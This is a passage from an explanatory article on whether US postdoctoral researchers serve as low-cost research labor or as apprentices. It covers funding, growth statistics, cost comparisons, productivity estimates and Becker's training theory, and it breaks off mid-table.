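# Postdocs as Low-Cost Research Labor or Apprentices in Training

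## What a postdoc is and why their numbers grew

A postdoctoral researcher, or postdoc, has a doctorate and holds a temporary research job, usually in a university, before moving to something more permanent. The job is also called a postdoc. The principal investigator (PI), the senior researcher who leads a group and holds its grants, hires postdocs to run experiments, write papers and help supervise students. In return, postdocs should learn how to lead research. In the 1960s, the job was often a fairly short step toward a tenure-track post, a faculty job that can become permanent after review.

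US universities had about 18,000 postdocs in 1979 and almost 70,000 in 2024, while faculty numbers grew far more slowly. Economists of science disagree about what the job has become. Some see postdocs as cheap, skilled labor for principal investigators. Others still see them as apprentices, or as people queuing for faculty posts that most will not get. The debate is mainly about biomedicine, which has the most postdocs. It also applies to university groups that study how to keep AI systems safe and under human control, though they hire far fewer postdocs.

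### The official definition, and who pays

For a long time universities had no common definition of a postdoc. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, listed the criteria some institutions were trying out: a doctorate, full-time research, a temporary appointment, and an expectation that the postdoc would publish. Another criterion was that the appointment be "viewed as an apprenticeship" for a research career.

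In January 2007 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other academic science, agreed on a definition of a postdoc. NSF (2007), writing to the National Postdoctoral Association, defined a postdoc as someone with a doctorate or its equivalent who is in a "temporary and defined period of mentored advanced training" meant to build the "professional skills and research independence" needed for "his or her chosen career path".

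The older criteria were geared toward a research career. The 2007 wording does not specify a career, so a postdoc who takes a job with no research in it can still count as a success if the training was useful there. This makes the definition easier to meet. It also sets no maximum term and no minimum amount of mentoring.

Congress went slightly further a few months later. Under the U.S. Code's *Postdoctoral research fellows* (2007), NSF must require grant applicants who budget for postdocs to describe the mentoring they will provide, such as career counseling or practice in writing grant applications, and reviewers must consider that description. The rule applies only to NSF, and NIH supports about five times as many postdocs.

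Research grants support most US academic postdocs, although the definition suggests funding meant for training. A fellowship (at NIH, mainly the F32) goes to a named postdoc for that person's own training and research. A traineeship is a place on a university's training grant. A research grant (at NIH, mainly the R01) goes to a PI for a project, and the PI pays postdocs out of it. Ginther and Rosenbloom (2025), in *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions*, calculate that in 2023 research grants supported 62 percent of US academic postdocs, fellowships and traineeships together 14 percent, and other arrangements 24 percent. In 2010 the shares were 65, 18 and 17 percent.

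The split has barely changed since. In 2024, 42,520 postdocs were on research grants and 9,719 were on fellowships or traineeships, according to *Imputation for nonresponse in totals for postdoctoral appointees*, a table from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the NSF office that counts scientists. Federal agencies were the main source of money for just under half of all postdocs, and universities' own funds were the main source for a quarter.

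A postdoc on a research grant works toward aims that the PI has promised to a funder, and depends on the PI for the next year's salary. The PI can still train them well, and a postdoc on a fellowship can also end up in a group where nobody has time for them. But only about one postdoc in seven has the kind of funding that best fits the official definition.

### From Johns Hopkins to "disappointments"

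Postdocs began as fellowships. In 1876, the year it opened, Johns Hopkins University offered twenty fellowships to young men starting in research, and four went to men who already had doctorates. After the First World War the National Research Council, the Academies' research arm, used Rockefeller Foundation money to set up fellowships in physics and chemistry, and in 1922 the foundation gave more money for medical science. Ginther and Rosenbloom, who trace this history, note that postdocs remained few and attracted little attention.

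Federal money increased the number of postdocs after 1945, as NIH began to pay for postdoctoral fellows in medicine. Bernard Berelson surveyed the leading research universities in the early 1960s and estimated that there had been close to 10,000 postdocs in 1960, about 8,000 of them in higher education. He considered the arrangement a clear success, both for research and for the universities that later hired these people. A National Research Council study found 16,000 postdocs in higher education in 1967, double Berelson's figure for 1960. More than half worked in the life sciences and under 3 percent in engineering.

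The council's 1969 report on that study was positive about postdocs. It advised that future professors would almost certainly need a postdoc and would mostly enjoy the "apprentice role", with the pressures of the doctorate and its near-poverty stipend behind them. Its only serious criticism was that universities hardly noticed postdocs. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the nickname "invisible university" dates from this study.

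Twelve years later the council called its next report *Postdoctoral Appointments and Disappointments*. Faculty jobs had become harder to find, and the MIT physicist Lee Grodzins had predicted in 1976 that the shortage would drive some strong doctorate holders into industry. Most postdocs still took the job for reasons that fit an apprenticeship. In the council's survey, 84 percent had taken it to gain research experience, work with a particular group or change fields, and 16 percent because they could find nothing else. But many had trouble finding a job afterward. Almost 40 percent of those who had earned doctorates in chemistry and physics in 1972 reported staying on as postdocs for lack of a job, as did nearly 30 percent in the biosciences. The council also criticized low pay, unclear status and the scarcity of women, who made up about a fifth of postdocs in 1981 and make up 44 percent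 now.

The disappointment came after a decade in which postdoc numbers grew by only about 1 percent a year, according to the available counts. A shortage of positions to move into was enough to cause it, even without a rapid increase in postdocs.

By 2000, when another National Academies committee studied postdocs, complaints had shifted to the training itself. The committee found that training varied widely from place to place, that mentoring was often limited, and that universities had still not decided what kind of employee a postdoc was.

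### How many there are

The standard count comes from NCSES, which asks every US institution that grants research degrees in science, engineering or health how many postdocs it has each fall. Its *Survey of Graduate Students and Postdoctorates in Science and Engineering* (2026) reports 18,101 postdocs in 1979, 66,247 in 2019 and 65,850 in 2023. Ginther and Rosenbloom's 2025 draft gives 68,500 for 2019, but it cites these same tables, so the published number is the better one.

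The number of postdocs fell for three years after 2019 and then recovered, and 2019 is no longer the peak. NCSES's *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* reports 69,877 postdocs in fall 2024, a record at the time. In the 2026 version of their paper, the economists Ginther and Rosenbloom think it likely that the country has passed "peak postdoc", which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 record. They may still be right about the trend, since they base the forecast partly on tighter immigration policy and higher pay.

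The early totals are probably too low because some postdocs with their own fellowships were not university employees, and individual professors hired others without much central record. In 2010 NCSES expanded the postdoc part of the survey and pressed universities to find the right person to fill it in. The total rose from 57,805 to 63,439 in a single year, and NCSES does not know how much of the increase was real. It also revised the survey in 2007, 2014 and 2017, but published figures for each of those years on both the old and the new basis. Those revisions hardly changed the postdoc total, and the largest change, in 2014, added about 1,200 people.

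The reported number of postdocs grew 3.7-fold between 1979 and 2019. If the 2010 jump came entirely from better counting, the growth was about 3.3-fold. Either way, the number of postdocs grew much faster than the number of full-time science and engineering faculty, which rose 88 percent between 1977 and 2017.

There is a larger discrepancy between the university survey and the other federal source, the Survey of Doctorate Recipients, which NCSES also runs. For 2017, the Survey of Doctorate Recipients gave 18,400 postdocs in academic institutions, while the university survey gave 64,733, three and a half times as many.

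The main reason is that the Survey of Doctorate Recipients follows people who earned doctorates in the United States, and many postdocs earned theirs abroad. In 2024 universities reported 24,512 postdocs with US doctorates, 21,647 with foreign ones and 23,718 whose doctorate's origin they did not know. Foreign training probably does not explain the whole gap, because the postdocs with a confirmed US doctorate alone outnumber the 18,400, and the total grew by only 8 percent between the two counts. Timing may explain some of the rest. No postdoc in the survey's 1995, 2001 and 2003 rounds was less than ten months past the doctorate, so the survey seems to have missed the newest graduates, who are especially likely to be postdocs.

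This difference also affects research. Economists who study postdocs' later careers usually rely on the Survey of Doctorate Recipients, because it follows the same people over years and records their jobs. The economists' findings on careers and pay therefore describe postdocs with U.S. doctorates, and provide little information about the large group who arrived with a doctorate from elsewhere.

### Why the numbers grew

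By 1998, when the NIH budget began to double, the number of postdocs had already more than doubled, from 18,101 to 40,086, growing at a little over 4 percent a year. Accounts of the growth usually start with the NIH increase, which cannot explain this earlier rise. One explanation, from the economist Benjamin Jones and coauthors, is that science has become more complex, so researchers need longer training before they can work at the frontier. If so, some of the growth is what an apprenticeship system should produce. Another explanation is that the country was already training more scientists than it had research jobs for. The National Research Council warned of this in the life sciences in 1998, before the extra NIH money had reached anyone.

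In 1994, universities also lost the power to make professors retire at a fixed age. A university with 300 faculty posts whose professors each stay for thirty years has ten openings a year. If they stay for thirty-six years, it has a little over eight, and the number does not recover unless the university creates posts. Ghaffarzadegan and Xu estimated in 2018 that tenure-track hiring of younger scientists fell by roughly 20 percent after the change. Their figure comes from a simulation and depends on its assumptions, but a decline is hard to dispute. With fewer openings, more new PhDs have to wait for a faculty post, and a postdoc is the obvious place to do so.

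Congress raised the NIH budget from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, according to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015). (Ginther and Rosenbloom give smaller figures, $9.8 billion and $19.6 billion, which also show a doubling.) Compared with the average for 1995 to 1998, NIH made 47 percent more awards in 2003, and the average grant was 23 percent larger after inflation. Applications rose almost as fast as awards, so a PI's chance of winning a grant stayed at about 30 percent. But the winners had more to spend, and faculty numbers were growing slowly, so the money went into hiring people to work under existing professors.

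American universities could not supply those people at once, because a biomedical doctorate takes six years or more. Laboratories hired from abroad. The NCSES counts by citizenship, which cover all fields, show how complete the shift was:

| Year | All postdocs | US citizens and permanent residents | Temporary visa holders | Share on temporary visas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 18,399 | 11,893 | 6,506 | 35.4% |
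| 1998 | 40,086 | 19,710 | 20,376 | 50.8% |
| 2003 | 46,728 | 19,663 | 27,065 | 57.9% |
| 2009 | 57,805 | 27,105 | 30,700 | 53.1% |
| 2019 | 66,247 | 29,452 | 36,795 | 55.5% |
| 2024 | 69,877 | 29,131 | 40,746 | 58.3% |

Between 1998 and 2003 the number of postdocs who were citizens or permanent residents fell by 47, and temporary visa holders accounted for all of the net growth. Agres reports in *Best and worst of times for biomedical scientists* that the budget rose steeply, but neither the number of new US doctorates nor the percentage of them taking postdocs rose with it.

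The visa figures are only a proxy for where people trained, since many temporary visa holders earned their doctorates at American universities. But they show that reliance on foreign researchers was not a passing response to the doubling. Temporary visa holders accounted for nearly two thirds of the growth in postdocs between 1980 and 1998 and have been a majority every year since 1996. Ginther and Rosenbloom give several reasons. Postdoc pay has historically been very low, and US citizens often have better-paid alternatives. Foreign researchers may have other motives for taking the job, and universities face no cap on the visas they use to hire them. In the biomedical sciences in 2023, the share of temporary visa holders was 35 percentage points higher among postdocs than among new doctorates.

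The American response came later, and at a bad time. The new grants also paid for doctoral students, and Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013), in *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, studied how prospective students reacted. Enrollment followed current conditions rather than the job market students would face six years later, when everyone else enrolling would also graduate. A 1 percent rise in biomedical scientists' relative wages was associated with about 3.4 percent more enrollment, and each additional NIH-funded place for a student brought in about one more new student the same year. Economists call this a cobweb pattern, as when farmers plant according to this year's price and all bring their crops to market together.

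These students finished as the budget stopped growing. US universities awarded about 8,500 life science doctorates a year from 1998 to 2004 and about 12,000 in 2012. Permanent faculty posts did not increase to match. Ginther and Rosenbloom report that the share of new life science doctorates with no definite job at graduation rose from 27.6 percent in 1998 to 37 percent in 2012. Among those with definite plans, the share going into a postdoc rose from about 61 percent to a peak of 70 percent in 2010. The table shows this later wave between 2003 and 2009, when the number of postdocs who were citizens or permanent residents rose 38 percent and the number on temporary visas rose only 13 percent.

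The two waves had different causes. While PIs were competing for staff, biomedical scientists' pay rose relative to that of comparable graduates, as one would expect if demand was drawing people in. After about 2006, new doctorates outnumbered new jobs, relative starting pay fell and postdocs lasted longer, which suggests that the second wave came from a growing supply of doctorates. Ginther's slides fit this sequence. Biomedicine had 2.7 postdocs for every doctorate awarded in 1994 and more than 3 in 2004, after which the ratio gradually fell to about 2 as the larger classes graduated.

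The number of postdocs also rises when people stay in the position longer, and this may have happened too. Hur and colleagues compared US-trained biomedical postdocs before and during the budget increase and found that postdocs lasted longer during the increase but did not produce more publications. The lengthening was among US citizens; foreign-born permanent residents published more and did not stay longer. Agres, however, reports that postdocs were becoming both shorter and less common among American biomedical scientists, so the evidence on length during those years is mixed.

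According to NCSES tables, the number of postdocs in biological and health fields grew about 40 percent between 2000 and 2010, from 29,625, though improved counting in 2010 may account for part of the increase. A later decline left the total about 29 percent above its 2000 level in 2023. Ginther and Rosenbloom's 2025 draft gives two growth figures that cannot both be true. It reports that biomedical postdocs increased by 134 percent between 2000 and 2010, but also that biomedical and health postdocs increased by only about 30 percent since 2000, nearly all of it in that same decade. The 134 percent figure is too high, because it would put the 2010 total for biological and health fields above 69,000, more than the 63,439 postdocs that universities reported in all fields combined.

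The NIH doubling explains a good part of the growth between 2000 and 2010, when biological and health fields accounted for about three in five additional postdocs, but much less of the change before or since. Engineering grew from 3,313 postdocs in 2000 to 9,051 in 2023 with funding from other sources. In biomedicine, the link between funding and postdoc numbers has weakened. NIH grants shrank in real terms after the boom, yet postdoc numbers did not fall, and when the number of R01 grants rose by 31 percent from 2017 onward, the number of biomedical postdocs fell by 7 percent. Ginther and Rosenbloom call this puzzling. If PIs simply hired as many postdocs as their grants would pay for, the numbers should have gone down and then up.

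## The case that postdocs are low-cost labor

One explanation for the growth in postdocs is that they are good value to the people who hire them. Paula Stephan, an economist at Georgia State University, has made this argument for more than a decade, including in a 2013 piece titled *How to Exploit Postdocs*. In a 2012 comment in *Nature*, quoted in The Finch and Pea's *Nature on science's perverse financial incentives* (2012), she wrote that postdocs earned around half to two-thirds as much as staff scientists, researchers with doctorates whom a PI employs long term with no promise of training. Postdocs also brought new ideas, she wrote, and a university could let them go when budgets fell. In an interview reposted in Bethlehem Road's *How Economics Shapes Science* (2012), she called this way of staffing laboratories a "pyramid scheme" because it produces many more researchers than the job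 market can absorb.

In *A fair deal for PhD students and postdocs*, Henry Bourne (2013), a pharmacologist at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks that using trainees as the workforce made excellent sense in the early 1970s, when universities and companies had plenty of permanent research jobs for them. As those jobs became harder to find, laboratories kept the arrangement because trainees were "smart and they were cheap". Universities went along with it because every grant also brings in overhead payments, and more trainees meant more papers, which meant more grants. Senior postdocs who could not find permanent posts collected in what Bourne calls a "holding tank".

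In 2014, the senior biomedical scientists Bruce Alberts, Marc Kirschner, Shirley Tilghman and Harold Varmus wrote that American laboratories had not relied on staff scientists partly because they are paid more than students and postdocs, according to The Cancer Letter's *Varmus, et al. Propose a Strategy For Saving Biomedical Research*.

The argument does not depend on PIs being cynical. Bourne says many of his colleagues reject the idea that they recruit PhD students as cheap labor, and the opponents who worry him most are sincere investigators who know from experience what good mentoring can do. But PIs face the same prices whether or not they love teaching. If a PI who loves teaching spends grant money on expensive staff and publishes less as a result, that PI is less likely to win the next grant.

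### What the PI gains and does not pay

In *Economics of Postdoctoral Position* (2021), a set of lecture slides, Stephan explains lab staffing from the PI's side. Research has become so specialized that hardly anyone publishes alone, so the PI needs collaborators. The PI also needs grants, because universities depend on them for overheads and part of faculty salaries. Reviewers judge grant applications partly on the PI's publications. PIs with federal grants spend 42 percent of their research time on grant administration, which leaves much of the experimental work to graduate students, postdocs or staff scientists.

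Postdocs are more skilled than students and, Stephan suggests, possibly more motivated than staff scientists. A PI can commit to them for only a year or two at a time. Some arrive with their own fellowships and cost the PI very little. Under NIH's *Ruth L. Kirschstein National Research Service Award (NRSA) Stipends* (2026), a new F32 fellow receives $63,480 a year, and the university receives another $12,400 toward health insurance and other expenses.

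The postdoc's papers carry the PI's name and strengthen their next grant application. Ginther and Rosenbloom cite an earlier study of theirs which found that, in chemistry, universities with more postdocs in one period received more federal research money in later periods. Strong departments attract both postdocs and money, so the study does not prove that the postdocs brought in the grants, but its finding is consistent with that.

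If a postdoc works for five years and then cannot find a research job, the PI still has the papers, may have used them to renew the grant, and can hire a successor. The postdoc has given up years of better pay. Taxpayers have paid for a long scientific education and get less research from it than they expected, so Stephan says that postdocs are not really cheap, although they are cheap for the PI. Economists call these losses external costs, meaning that the person who makes the decision does not pay them.

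PIs whose postdocs do badly could lose applicants, but only if applicants find out. Stephan reports that doctoral programs rarely publish what jobs their graduates get and that many postdocs hear about careers only from their own PI, so this check on PIs is probably weak.

Funders can also push PIs toward postdocs. The journalist Kendall Powell interviewed several lab heads for *The Future of the Postdoc* (2015), a feature in *Nature*. When Anne Carpenter, a computational biologist at the Broad Institute, asked for extra grant money to hire permanent scientists, reviewers questioned why she was using such expensive staff. Leslie Leinwand, at the University of Colorado Boulder, had two postdocs who had worked with her for nearly two decades. Making them staff scientists would have cost nearly two-thirds of the annual budget of a typical R01 grant. Jennifer Lippincott-Schwartz did employ two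 permanent staff scientists, each costing $20,000 to $30,000 more than a typical postdoc, but she worked in NIH's own labs and could ask the agency for a bigger annual budget. A few interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they suggest that PIs who want permanent staff may be unable to pay for them.

### What an hour of research costs

Stephan's 2021 slides put the cost of a postdoc at half to two-thirds that of a graduate student or staff scientist on many campuses. Postdoc pay has risen since then, so the table gives estimates of what each kind of researcher costs a PI in 2026, in the first year of employment.

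| Researcher | Pay | Tuition | Benefits | Yearly cost | Hours a year | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoc | $63,480 | none | $16,695 | $80,175 | 2,650 | $30.25 |
| Graduate student | $29,364 | $16,000 | $4,750 | $50,114 | 1,500 | $33.41 |
| Staff scientist | $79,400 | none | $20,882 | $100,282 | 2,000 | $50.14 |

The postdoc's and student's pay comes from the 2026 NIH scale. Tuition is the most that NIH will pay per student on its training awards, and the student's benefits are those awards' allowance for health insurance and other expenses. The staff scientist earns the lowest salary in the University of California's *Table 37B Represented Project (e.g., Scientist) Series Fiscal Year Salary Scale*. The postdoc and the staff scientist both have the 26.3 percent benefits rate that the University of Alabama at Birmingham's *FY27 Proposal Budget Resources* (2026) lists for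 postdocs. This probably understates the staff scientist's cost, because Stephan says that staff benefits are significantly more expensive. The postdoc's hours are the average that postdocs in the life and physical sciences reported, and the student's are the top of Stephan's range of 1,200 to 1,500. The staff scientist works forty hours a week for fifty weeks. The table leaves out overheads, supplies and the PI's time.

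On these assumptions, an hour of a postdoc's work costs 60 percent as much as an hour of a staff scientist's, which agrees with Stephan. The postdoc's advantage over the student is only about 10 percent, and it depends on a doubtful figure for the student's hours. A student who works more than about 1,660 hours a year, or 33 hours a week, costs less per hour than the postdoc. Stephan's range seems to cover only the hours of a paid assistantship, and a biomedical student whose thesis is one of the laboratory's projects surely works longer than that, so the student may well be the cheapest of the three per hour.

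Tuition can change this. University of Michigan's *NRSA Stipend Levels and GSRA Max* explains that NIH caps the amount a research grant can pay for a graduate assistant, including salary, benefits and tuition, at the pay of a first-year postdoc. A student at that cap costs $63,480, or $42 an hour for 1,500 hours. In engineering at Birmingham, by contrast, a PI should budget $50,588 a year for a doctoral student and $71,233 for a postdoc. (The postdoc's salary there is $56,400, about $7,000 below the NIH entry stipend, so the NIH scale is not a minimum everywhere.) A PI with a fixed budget may care more about these yearly totals than about hours. On the table's figures, two postdocs cost slightly more than three students.

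At the University of California, most of the saving from hiring a postdoc instead of a staff scientist comes from long hours for which the postdoc gets no extra pay. Entry pay for postdocs rose from $69,073 to about $71,500 in October, when the University of California (2026) raised its postdoc scale by 3.5 percent under a union contract. That is 90 percent of the entry salary for a staff scientist. If both worked 2,000 hours, a PI would save only a tenth by hiring the postdoc. If the postdoc worked 2,650 hours, the saving per hour would be about a third. The salary gap is wider in engineering, where the lowest staff salary in the University of California's *Table 38B Represented Project (e.g., Scientist) Series Business/Economics/Engineering Fiscal Year Salary Scale* is $100,400, so an entry-level postdoc earns 71 percent as much.

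Cost per hour doesn't account for skill. Tilghman, who led a 2012 study of the NIH workforce, told Powell that one staff scientist can do the work of three less-experienced researchers. At the yearly costs in the table, a staff scientist needs to do the work of only 1.25 postdocs to be worth the money. If Tilghman is even half right, PIs who hire postdocs to save money are making a mistake. Her estimate is a judgment, though, and Ginther and Rosenbloom say a detailed analysis of how PIs substitute among students, postdocs and staff scientists is still needed. Until then, the claim that postdocs are cheap is based on salaries and hours.

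### Whether low pay is the price of training

Low pay alone does not show that postdocs are labor rather than apprentices. Economists' standard explanation for trainees' low pay is that an employer who teaches skills useful anywhere cannot be sure of getting anything back, since the worker may leave, so the worker pays for the training by accepting a lower wage. Stephan describes the low wage, on this account, as a down payment on a research career. Gerry Rubin, now a senior group leader at the Janelia Research Campus, remembers his postdoc in those terms. In the mid-1970s he worked up to 80 hours a week for less than the minimum wage. "No one felt exploited," he said in The Transmitter's *Static pay, shrinking prospects fuel neuroscience postdoc decline*, because postdocs learned new things and were soon "out the door". He was on the faculty at Harvard Medical School after two years.

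Stephan's preferred explanation is that salaries stay low because PIs can fill postdoc positions anyway. American universities produce plenty of PhDs, many more arrive from abroad, and a postdoc is the job people take by default.

If low pay covers the cost of training, pay should rise quickly as a postdoc learns the job and needs less teaching. Stephan thinks postdocs do receive less training over time. Yet on the 2026 NIH scale, a postdoc with two years of experience receives 1.4 percent more than the entry stipend, and one with four years receives 9 percent more. A postdoc with seven or more years receives $77,076, still less than a new staff scientist at the University of California.

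That favors Stephan's explanation, although the NIH scale is weak evidence about the market. The NIH sets the scale for people on its own training awards, whom it supports for no more than three years. It says that the upper levels exist for people who have done other health-related work, and that it does not intend them as an endorsement of long postdocs. But many universities copy the scale for postdocs on research grants, who can stay much longer.

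### What postdocs add to a group's output

The argument so far depends on postdocs producing a lot of research, and authorship is one sign that they do. A paper's first author is usually the person who did most of the work. Stephan and the economist Grant Black looked at a sample of papers and found that 42 percent of the 137 first authors were postdocs and 30 percent were graduate students.

Simon Davy, who heads the school of biological sciences at Victoria University of Wellington, told Powell that having a couple of postdocs over five or six years had tripled his group's productivity. Postdocs in New Zealand earn nearly as much as new permanent academics, and most laboratories there cannot afford them from research grants. After the government stopped funding roughly 90 postdoc posts in 2010, few of his department's 35 groups had a postdoc. A postdoc may make an unusually large difference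 where few groups have one, and Davy was also arguing for the funding to be restored.

Ginther and Rosenbloom tried to measure the contribution more systematically. They combined the federal count of postdocs and graduate students with federal spending on research and with records of faculty publications from Academic Analytics, a private company. Their data cover 2009 to 2022, seven fields, and up to 147 universities that together account for 90 percent of research spending. For each field they estimated this equation:

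p(i,t) = a(i) + τ(t) + b₁·pd(i,t) + b₂·r(i,t) + b₃·gs(i,t) + e(i,t)

Here p is publications per faculty member at university i in year t, pd is postdocs per faculty member, r is federal research money per faculty member, and gs is graduate students per faculty member. a(i) captures university characteristics that stay the same over the period, such as location or long-standing reputation, τ(t) captures anything that affects all universities in a given year, and e is the error. The coefficient b₁ is estimated from changes within universities. Because publications and postdocs are both measured per faculty member, b₁ is the number of extra publications associated with one extra postdoc, holding federal money and graduate students per faculty member constant.

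Ginther and Rosenbloom describe their results as publications "per year", but their outcome is the total for the current year and the two before it. Their year effects confirm this. In biomedicine, the year effect relative to 2009 is 1.9 in 2010 and 4.1 in 2011, then stays between 4.0 and 4.5. A three-year sum would produce this pattern with data that begin in 2009, because it would include one year of papers in 2009, two in 2010 and all three only from 2011. The table gives their three-year estimates alongside the same figures divided by three.

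| Field | Publications per extra postdoc, three-year sum | Standard error | Per year | Publications per extra graduate student, three-year sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Chemistry | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Chemical engineering | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Electrical engineering | 1.59 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Computer science | 2.06 | 1.08 | 0.69 | −0.02 |
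| Psychology | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Economics | 3.07 | 2.18 | 1.02 | 0.08 |

An extra postdoc in biomedicine who stays for the whole three years is thus associated with about 0.19 more publications a year, or one more every five years. The year effects imply that biomedical faculty each publish about two papers a year, so adding a postdoc for every faculty member would raise output by roughly a tenth. A postdoc's name certainly appears on more than 0.19 papers a year, because Ginther and Rosenbloom divide the credit for a paper among the faculty who wrote it, and some of postdocs' work may replace work students would have done. Still, the effect is much smaller than Davy's experience would suggest.

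The estimates for biomedicine, chemistry and electrical engineering are clearly above zero by the usual standard. Computer science has the largest effect that Ginther and Rosenbloom count as significant, but it is significant only at the looser 10 percent level. Its year effects fall from 7.1 in 2018 to 1.9 in 2022, and those for electrical engineering drop similarly. Computer scientists did not stop publishing in those years, so the company's coverage of their papers probably changed. The year effects correct for this only if the change affected all universities alike.

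In biomedicine, a postdoc looks much more cost-effective than a graduate student despite costing 1.6 times as much per year, because an extra student adds a statistically insignificant 0.09 publications over three years. In chemistry, a postdoc is associated with about twice as many publications as a student. In chemical engineering, the student does better, but the postdoc estimate is too imprecise to mean much.

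None of this proves that the postdocs caused the publications. A department that recruits an outstanding professor will probably gain both postdocs and papers, and controlling for federal money does not account for the professor's ability or private funding. Ginther and Rosenbloom say that a more detailed and causal analysis is needed. They point out that good proposals, which they cannot observe, attract both money and postdocs, and that postdocs may help write the proposals.

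The design also creates a timing problem. The three-year sum covers the year in which the universities counted the postdocs and the two years before it. A postdoc who started this fall cannot have written papers that appeared two years ago, but good papers from that year could easily have helped a PI hire a postdoc this fall, which makes postdocs look more productive than they are. The papers that the new postdoc writes may also appear too late to count toward the year of hiring, which makes postdocs look less productive than they are. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The period also includes the jump in 2010, when universities began counting postdocs more carefully, and errors of that kind usually pull an estimate toward zero.

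Other evidence comes from comparing universities. The ten universities with the most postdocs employ 30 percent of them but have only 16 percent of research funding. In biomedicine in 2022, the top tenth of universities had 43 percent of the postdocs and 24 percent of the faculty. Publications are more concentrated than faculty but less concentrated than postdocs. Ginther and Rosenbloom say this is consistent with a 2022 study in which Sam Zhang and coauthors attributed the higher productivity of faculty at prestigious universities to their larger numbers of funded graduate students and postdocs. If that is right, professors at these universities publish more mainly because they have more people working for them, which is what Stephan's account of the PI's incentives implies.

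But an extra person may not always be worth hiring. The Transmitter reports a 2010 analysis in which laboratories with direct costs above $700,000 published about as many papers as laboratories with lower budgets, in journals of similar standing. A 2015 study found that neither the number nor the impact of a laboratory's papers tracked its size. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that more postdocs mean more output. Both could be right if a first or second postdoc helps a great deal and a tenth hardly at all, which would also fit Davy's enthusiasm. Publication counts also do not measure originality. Ginther and Rosenbloom cite research suggesting that large teams do more incremental work and small ones more innovative work, and they say that nobody yet knows which kind postdocs do.

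Ginther and Rosenbloom's panel data also allow a test of whether PIs hire postdocs as they would buy any other input, with whatever money they have. An extra $1 million of federal research spending at a university was associated with 0.8 more postdocs in chemistry, 0.5 in psychology and 0.3 in chemical engineering. In biomedicine the figure was 0.05 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This counts against the argument of Stephan and Bourne, who write mainly about biomedicine. University budgets may not have varied enough over fourteen years to show a relationship, and Ginther and Rosenbloom admit that their estimates are imprecise. Even so, this version of the argument should have its strongest support in biomedicine, which has the most postdocs.

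### Whether productive postdocs go untrained

Stephan and Bourne also think that postdocs' research output crowds out their training. Ginther and Rosenbloom agree that opportunities for training have diminished as postdocs have done more of the research, but they concede that this is difficult to test convincingly. Their panel measures publications but not training, so they cannot use it to distinguish laboratories that publish because they teach well from those that publish because they work people hard.

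Labor and training are hard to separate in research, since people learn to do research mostly by doing it. A postdoc who designs an experiment, gets it to work and writes it up as first author gives the PI a paper and also gains what hiring committees look for. Stephan compares such papers to a get-out-of-jail-free card. The share of first authors who are postdocs therefore supports the apprenticeship view as much as the cheap labor view.

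The PI's incentives suggest which parts of training are likely to suffer. Teaching a postdoc a new imaging technique benefits the laboratory within months. Helping a postdoc develop a project to take away, or advising someone in the third year to leave for a company, takes the PI's time or means fewer papers, and brings the PI nothing in return. So if the incentives matter, postdocs should learn techniques well and get much less help in becoming independent. Stephan sees a strong training component in many postdoc positions, but says that in some laboratories it is minimal and PIs rely on postdocs for routine procedures.

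Bourne offers the closest thing to a test, though it concerns doctoral students. At the Watson School, a small graduate program at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, no student receives money from a PI's research grant, and students took 4.6 years on average to finish. Students took about 6.5 years in Bourne's program at UCSF, which supports them for three years and then often relies on their supervisors' grants. He suspects that his colleagues keep students longer partly to get the most out of them once they have learned to do research. He may be right, but the Watson School also set out to be fast, shortened its coursework and gave students more intensive mentoring. The comparison covers only 60 students there and 66 at UCSF. A slightly larger share of the UCSF students finished, and more of them stayed in research.

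According to Ginther and Rosenbloom's summary, a 2024 study by Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie found that postdocs on temporary visas earned less than postdocs who were US citizens, were monitored more closely by their supervisors, and were less likely to develop independent research agendas. This is close to what Stephan and Bourne describe, and most US postdocs are on temporary visas. The two groups may differ in their prior training and in what they want from the job, so the study cannot show that PIs chose to treat them differently.

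## The case that postdocs are apprentices

A laboratory might pay postdocs little, work them hard and put the PI's name on their papers whether it was using them as cheap labor or training them well. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Postdoctoral Experience for Scientists and Engineers* (2000) treats these years as training and calls the postdoc "first and foremost a period of apprenticeship". It describes good mentoring, including regular feedback and practice in writing papers and grant proposals, as a postdoc's right in return for low pay and work on the PI's project.

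### Why trainees pay for general skills

In *Investment in Human Capital*, Becker (1962) distinguished two kinds of on-the-job training. General training makes a worker more productive at many employers. A doctor who interns at one hospital can use the same skills at another. Specific training helps only at the firm that provides it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2005) gives astronaut training as an example, and adds that almost all real training mixes the two. For a postdoc, writing grant applications is a general skill, while knowing the quirks of a microscope that the PI built is a mostly specific one.

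Training costs something, because the trainee's time, the teacher's time and the materials could have gone into current output. An employer who paid these costs for general training would get nothing back, because competitors would offer the trained worker a wage that matched the higher productivity. So the trainee pays, through the low wage that Stephan compares to a down payment, and keeps the whole of the later raise. Becker writes the condition for the training period as

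MP + G = W + C

MP is what the worker could produce in that period without spending any time on training, and W is the wage. C is the full cost of training, including the output lost while the worker is learning. G is what the employer gets back later by paying the trained worker less than the worker produces. When training is general and employers compete, G is zero, so

W = MP − C

The trainee's wage falls short of what they could have produced by exactly the cost of the training.

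The table applies this to two hypothetical postdocs with the same salary. One spends a fifth of the week learning, and the PI spends $10,000 a year on teaching and materials. The other spends the whole week producing results and learns nothing new.

| Per year | Trained postdoc | Untrained postdoc |
|---|---|---|
| Output if working full time | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Output lost to learning | $20,000 | $0 |
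| PI's spending on teaching | $10,000 | $0 |
| Wage | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Left over for the PI | $0 | $30,000 |
| Output, and competitive wage, afterward | $120,000 | $100,000 |

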